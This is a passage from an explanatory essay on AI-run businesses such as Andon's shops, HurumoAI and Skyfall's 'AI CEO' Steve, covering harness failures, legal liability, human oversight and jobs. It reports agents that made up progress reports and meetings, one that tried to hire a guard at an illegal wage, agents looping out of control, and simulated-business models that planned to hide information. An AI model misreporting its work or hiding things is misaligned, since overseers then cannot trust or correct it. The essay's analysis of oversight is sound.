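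Mona had lost 715 kronor by lunchtime on the day of the June visit. Losing that much every day would have emptied its account within a month, but the café was still open in November. Either the café stopped losing money for a time or, more likely, Andon paid to keep it open.

### HurumoAI, a start-up with one human

Ratliff co-founded HurumoAI in the summer of 2025 and staffed it with agents he made on Lindy.AI, a platform for building AI agents. Each had a name, a job title, an email address and a phone number. Kyle was co-chief executive, Megan ran sales and marketing, and Ash was in charge of technology.

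The agents helped build a working app, Sloth Surf, which procrastinates online on its user's behalf. It attracted thousands of early users, according to Gizmochina. This shows that the agents could produce something people would try, but many of those users may have come out of curiosity about an all-AI company, as people did in Stockholm.

The agents also reported work they had not done. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* (2025) mentions made-up progress reports, meetings and hikes. Claw Times concluded that agents can build things but "cannot be trusted to tell you what they built".

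Their memory could make such inventions last. A question that came up in Clearer Thinking's interview with Ratliff was what false selves an agent might create if its memory is a growing log. Suppose Ash tells Ratliff on the phone that user testing went well, although nobody has tested anything. The log records the call. The next time Ash runs, it reads in the log that testing went well and tells Megan, who puts it in the marketing plan. A larger memory would not help, because the log would still contain the false statement. The harness would have to store test results separately from what agents say about them.

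The agents also had trouble stopping. An LLM does nothing until something prompts it, so the harness needs triggers to start an agent and conditions to stop it. Without a stopping condition, two agents that answer every message can keep replying to each other for as long as someone pays. Ratliff's agents started planning company off-sites in the wilderness. Tangermann's *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos* quotes a remark that they "basically talked themselves to death".

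Ratliff wrote that "the only human involved was me", in a passage reproduced in Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*. He was the only human on the staff, but a Stanford researcher helped him build the agents' memory and autonomy, according to a summary of Shell Game's *Minimum Viable Company* (2025), the first episode of his podcast about the company. Ratliff also had a story to tell, and a week in which the agents did as he asked would have given him little material. HurumoAI is good evidence that these failures happen, but we can't infer much from it about how often they do.

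### Rocketable and Skyfall's claim to be first

Rocketable is closer to Skyfall's plan than any of the shops are. In its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the company describes tools meant to "replace the entire org chart of a software company" with agents. It develops these tools by automating products it owns. Its founder, Alan Wells, previously worked on robotaxis at Cruise and self-driving trucks at Uber.

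The two companies also see the problem similarly. Rocketable argues that even superintelligent agents in each department would not be enough, because they would also need common goals, feedback from the product's results and training in how to divide up resources. Skyfall relies on its world model for part of this. Rocketable says it aims to build a software company with no human employees, whereas Skyfall now keeps a human owner for the critical decisions.

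As far as is publicly known, Rocketable has neither named a business it has bought nor published a result. Skyfall has at least given two revenue figures, though they are incomplete.

Skyfall calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO", but Seymour Cash already held that title at Anthropic's shop in 2025, and Kyle shared it at HurumoAI. Steve was also not the first AI to manage a whole business, since Luna was doing that three months before Skyfall announced its plan. Skyfall may have been the first to buy an existing software business, hand it to an AI and report the results. Whether it was the first to make such a purchase depends on when Rocketable acquired its first product.

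### Faults in the model and faults in the harness

Some of the failures came mainly from the harness. Claudius sold cubes at a loss partly because it had no reliable way to check what it had paid for them, so Anthropic added the cost to the inventory list.

Forgetting is another example. Hanna Petersson of Andon told the Associated Press that when an old order drops out of Mona's context window, the text an LLM can process at once, Mona "completely forgets" it. Luna lost its own staff handbook in much the same way. Ordinary stock software that counted the gloves would solve most of Mona's problem, and the harness could load the handbook whenever Luna dealt with an employee.

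Andon ran an informal test of this when it switched Mona from Gemini to GPT-5.5. A barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told Nextgov/FCW that the earlier Mona had been relaxed, while the new one checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. On the day of the visit, most of the menu was unavailable, including the cinnamon buns, which Mona had not ordered. The new LLM changed the management style but did not fix the ordering problems. If Andon changed nothing else, this suggests that the harness causes those problems.

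Excessive generosity looks more like a fault in the model. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Seymour Cash could not correct this because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same weaknesses. Luna first responded to the employee's record with a warning, even after Andon had pointed it to the rules. Stronger instructions reduced the discounts at Anthropic's shop, so a harness can partly make up for such a weakness.

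A third group of failures arises between agents. In the nights of "transcendence", the off-site planning at HurumoAI and the deadlock between two of Steve's agents, agents kept responding to each other and nothing stopped them. A better model might notice the loop sooner, but a limit on the number of messages would be cheaper and more dependable.

The two Andon premises may be losing money mainly for reasons other than bad management. A new café with high set-up costs and no regular customers could lose money under a competent human too, and Andon has no human-run café for comparison. Petersson advises large companies to build an AI-run "shadow copy" of themselves. Andon could do the reverse by asking an experienced café manager to write down each day what they would have ordered and charged.

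### What newer models improved

Agents have progressed most clearly in the range of work they can take on. In 2025 Claudius ran a shop from a refrigerator and tried to hire a guard at an illegal wage. A year later, Luna and Mona had recruited staff, found suppliers and set up premises. Fortune also reported Petersson's claim that his agents had passed government labour inspections.

Luna runs on a newer model than Claudius did in the second phase, but has lost much more money. Its business is also much harder, because it has to pay rent and wages and attract passers-by, while Claudius had a captive market of colleagues in an office. We can therefore learn little about the models by comparing the two.

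Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are also older than the models that now lead Vending-Bench 2, so these trials may understate what current agents could do. Andon could test this by giving Luna a newer model and keeping the budget, tools and instructions the same. It would need several months of accounts from before and after the change, because a shop with so few customers can have a good week by chance.

### How much people helped

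The record of the dismissal in San Francisco shows that people at Andon prompted, reviewed and carried out that important decision. This contradicts Petersson's claim to Fortune that his agents run businesses "without a single human decision-maker". Andon also formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This protection is sensible, but it means Luna does not bear the full responsibilities of an employer.

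Less visible help comes from people who correct an agent in passing. A barista explained about the eggs, and an Anthropic employee pointed out the law on onions. The café's staff can also call on a woman from Andon who lives nearby and handles the till and technical problems, though Nextgov/FCW reported that she rarely comes by. None of these people ran the businesses, but the businesses would have done worse without them, and a profit figure would not show their contribution.

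Anthropic acknowledged that its agents "still needed a great deal of human support", both to move goods and to get them out of trouble with customers. Claudius also had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. That check would have stopped many of the odder deliveries in Stockholm, though it would have taken up someone's time.

A software business doesn't need anyone to stack shelves or let in a driver at 5 a.m., so Steve should need less of that kind of help. But outsiders would find it harder to see the help it did get. At the café, a visitor can at least watch a barista work around a missing delivery.

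When Andon Market opened, someone on Hacker News asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI ones. Luna replied with examples but did not supply the logs. It said it had approved orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards by itself, and had called on "the Board", its name for the people it reports to, when a checkout tool broke. It also wrote that if the shop failed, the failure would be its own and not that of "engineers pulling levers behind a curtain".

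## Who answers for a business run by AI

Luna wrote that if its shop failed, the failure would be its own, but an AI can't take legal responsibility for a shop. The money Luna spends belongs to Andon, and an angry customer would have to sue a person or a company. Kaheer Suleman, Skyfall's chief technology officer, said, "Humans should always remain responsible in some capacity" (quoted in UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing*, 2026). The article follows his remark with the question "What capacity?" Company law partly answers that question, and it requires less of people than Suleman's statement suggests.

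### What company law requires

Skyfall keeps its businesses anonymous, so outsiders can't look up their legal form or where they are based. Two likely places are Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, and Canada, where Skyfall has an office.

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being, so Steve cannot sit on the board. But the law also allows a business to be managed "under the direction of" its board, so the directors could leave the daily work to Steve and supervise it.

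Directors owe the company duties of loyalty and care when they supervise, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware corporate law. If directors meet those duties, courts generally defer to their business judgment, so directors would not be liable just because Steve chose a bad advertising campaign. Their position would be weaker if they had never looked at what Steve was doing.

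Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from staff and carefully chosen experts. It is unclear how far this covers Steve's forecasts. A forecast might count as a company record, but Steve is not an employee, and the law describes an outside expert as a "person".

A chief executive is an officer, not necessarily a director. Delaware lets each company decide its officers' titles and duties. Its law doesn't explicitly require officers to be human, but it seems to imply this by providing for officers who die or resign.

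Canada is stricter. The federal *Canada Business Corporations Act* (1985) requires directors and officers to be individuals, and it defines an individual as a natural person. Ontario has similar rules for directors, according to Bernstein's *Qualifications to be a Director of a Canadian Corporation*. In a company under the federal act, "AI CEO" can therefore only be a product name. The act also counts as an officer any individual who does work like that of a president or general manager, whatever their title. If someone at Skyfall makes the critical decisions for such a company, that person may legally be one of its officers.

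The rules are loosest for a limited liability company (LLC), a common legal form for small American businesses. Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* requires a manager to be a "person", but the term includes corporations, trusts and other entities. Skyfall could own and manage an LLC and use Steve to run it. The LLC would still have to name a human contact for its registered agent, who receives legal papers on its behalf. That contact needs only the authority to receive messages, not to make decisions.

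Delaware law lets an LLC's manager delegate any or all of its powers to other persons, but by default the manager keeps its position. Skyfall would therefore remain the manager whether or not software can count as a delegate. If Skyfall is itself a Delaware corporation, it must have human directors.

### A misleading price or a refused refund

Suppose Steve sells a year's subscription for $120 and promises a full refund to anyone who cancels within 30 days. A customer cancels on day 20, but the support agent has misread the period as 14 days and refuses the refund. The customer's contract is with the company, so the company owes the $120, even if nobody who works there knew about the refusal. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows automated programs to form a contract without a person reviewing their actions.

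A Canadian tribunal considered a similar dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site gave the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812.

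That tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But its reasoning would apply well to Steve, because a customer can't be expected to know which of a company's statements came from an unreliable program.

Regulators could also act over a misleading price. If Steve advertised a $10 subscription and added an unavoidable $5 fee at checkout, the US Federal Trade Commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive without proving intent to deceive. The company could not defend itself by saying that an AI wrote the page.

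Customers who win a claim may still not be repaid. The owners of a limited company can usually lose only what they put into it, and a tiny business may not have enough cash to repay many customers. People who knowingly take part in a deception can be personally liable, but it is harder to prove they knew when an AI chose the wording and nobody read it.

Responsibility would be harder to assign if Skyfall sold Steve to other owners. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The applicant argued that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, and employment law differs from consumer law, but a customer harmed by Steve might try a similar argument against Skyfall as well as the business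 that used Steve.

The policy engine might not prevent the wrongful refusal. In Skyfall's example, it holds any refund above $30 for the owner to review. Refusing a refund spends nothing, so a spending rule wouldn't stop it. The owner would need a separate rule for refusals, such as one that requires approval when Steve plans to refuse a customer who cites the refund policy.

### Whether the business would stop learning

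Besides objecting to unclear liability, UNLEASH argues that organisations learn through accountability, because information has to reach someone who has both the authority to change course and the responsibility for doing so. If the AI decides and a person bears the consequences, authority and responsibility are split between them.

Suppose Steve wrongly refuses 40 refunds of $120 each. A human support worker who had to answer 40 angry customers would probably ask the manager whether the rule was right. The manager could then change the rule, and would be to blame for keeping it. Steve's support agent has nothing at stake, and the owner might not hear about the refusals because none of them needed approval.

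The refusals would leave the business with $4,800 more in revenue than it should have. The customers might warn others or never return, but much of that damage could come after Skyfall's six months ended. A business could therefore double its revenue while the people responsible for it understood it less and less. After a year of approving Steve's proposals, an owner might no longer know enough about the customers to recognise a bad proposal.

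This is a strong objection, but the business could still learn. Steve compares its forecasts with results and edits its own instructions. Its log also keeps information that a human company might lose. UNLEASH describes employees who find faster ways to work with AI and tell nobody, because they would be given more work. Steve doesn't have that reason to hide what it learns, though some models running simulated businesses planned to hide things for other reasons.

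But Steve's own learning is not enough, because refusing the refunds would push revenue above its forecast and look like a success. A person has to notice that the money belongs to the customers.

Skyfall's records list the rule that applied to each decision, so after one complaint the owner could find every other refusal under the same rule and repay those customers. Few small companies could do that from memory. But the records can't show whether the rule was fair, and they help only if someone reads them.

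Approval rules also depend on how much time the owner has. Reviewing thirty requests a day at two minutes each would take an hour. For eight businesses, the number Skyfall plans to own, one person would need eight hours a day and would be tempted to approve everything.

An owner could catch some of the errors that approvals miss by checking a random sample of the decisions that ran automatically. If 20 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, an owner who read 50 at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Reading 150 would raise the chance to 96%. Complaints should also go straight to a person, because an agent that has misread the refund policy may misread the complaint too.

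So the "capacity" in Suleman's statement should mean that someone can see the mistakes, has time to think about them and can stop Steve, as well as being the human contact for an LLM-run company. Skyfall's promised public dashboards could let outsiders do part of that checking, and UNLEASH praises Skyfall for agreeing to publish its failures. But because the businesses are anonymous, a customer who was refused a refund would not know which dashboard to read.

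### The people who worked there

Skyfall was looking for a business with at most five employees or contractors. An owner who works alone loses the work by choosing to sell the business, but employees and contractors lose theirs without having that choice.

Sam Pasupalak promised employees a "generous departure package," which BetaKit reported would also apply at the larger companies he hopes to buy later. BetaKit did not give an amount. As Stanciuc noted, Skyfall has not said whether its three businesses had any staff, so it is not known whether anyone has needed a package.

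Pasupalak argues for automation by saying that "we don't want humans to do the boring, monotonous, operational tasks". He expects people to eventually move to creative work they care about, and compares AI to the printing press, which ended the need for scribes and moved their work elsewhere. BetaKit noted that some studies suggest AI may intensify work instead of reducing it.

Pasupalak's argument is most convincing for founders. According to UNLEASH, he estimates that he spends more than half his time on operations such as meetings, budgets and coordinating teams. A founder who hands invoicing to AI gets time back and still owns the company, but an employee whose job is to send the invoices loses a wage and may not be able to afford to do creative work instead.

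The printing press is also an imperfect comparison, because it automated one kind of work. Skyfall wants to automate every part of every business, an opportunity Pasupalak values "in the trillions". The closer it came to succeeding, the fewer jobs there would be for displaced workers to move into.

Pasupalak makes an exception for human relationships, which he accepts world models can't manage, and this is a reason to keep some of the staff. A support worker who has known the ten largest customers for years may be the only person who can persuade them to stay, and the business would lose that person through a departure package. Skyfall could keep such workers part-time and compare how many customers cancel with and without them.

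The coverage of Skyfall offers little evidence from 2026 about jobs at firms this small. BetaKit cited an open letter in which more than 200 economists and researchers warned of "large-scale job displacement", and noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had softened their 2025 predictions of mass white-collar job losses. Neither is a measure of actual job losses. PYMNTS reported that close to 7% of finance chiefs at large American companies had put AI agents to work on live finance tasks, and another 5% were running trials. Those figures measure adoption at large companies, not its effect on staff. In a firm with five employees, one departure removes a fifth of the workforce and is unlikely to make the news.

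### Why cheaper management could lead to more buyouts

An investor who buys a small company usually has to pay someone to run it. That cost doesn't shrink in proportion to the company, so many small firms are worth buying only if the buyer runs them personally. PYMNTS said private equity firms and search funds, in which investors back someone to find and buy a company, could benefit if software replaced paid managers.

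The two firms in this table are invented. A hired manager costs $120,000 a year, and an AI system costs $30,000, including a share of a human supervisor's time.

| Per year | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Costs other than management | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit with a hired manager | $80,000 | $0 |
| Profit with the AI system | $170,000 | $90,000 |

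If the larger firm cost $320,000, a buyer would recover the price in four years with a manager and in less than two with the AI. The change is greater for the smaller firm, which would be worthless to an investor who had to hire a manager, but which could earn $90,000 a year with the AI. Skyfall's AI could achieve this without doubling revenue, as long as it kept the business steady at a low enough cost.

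The investors might not keep all of the gain. If many buyers had similar systems, they would bid up the price against each other, and more of the gain would go to the founders who sold. Employees would not share in the higher price unless they owned part of the company.

Other buyers are combining acquisitions with AI. Mergers & Acquisitions' *A New Kind of Serial Acquirer* (2026) describes AIAI Holdings, which wants to buy founder-owned businesses, keep them permanently and improve their operations with AI. A permanent owner has more reason to worry about wrongly refused refunds than an investor who plans to sell after a year of fast growth, because the investor could leave the next buyer to deal with the loss of customers.

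The savings also depend on how much supervision the AI needs. If the smaller firm in the table needed a half-time supervisor at $60,000 a year on top of the $30,000, its profit would fall from $90,000 to $30,000. An investor could restore the profit by cutting the supervisor's hours, but would then be less likely to learn about the customers who were owed a refund.
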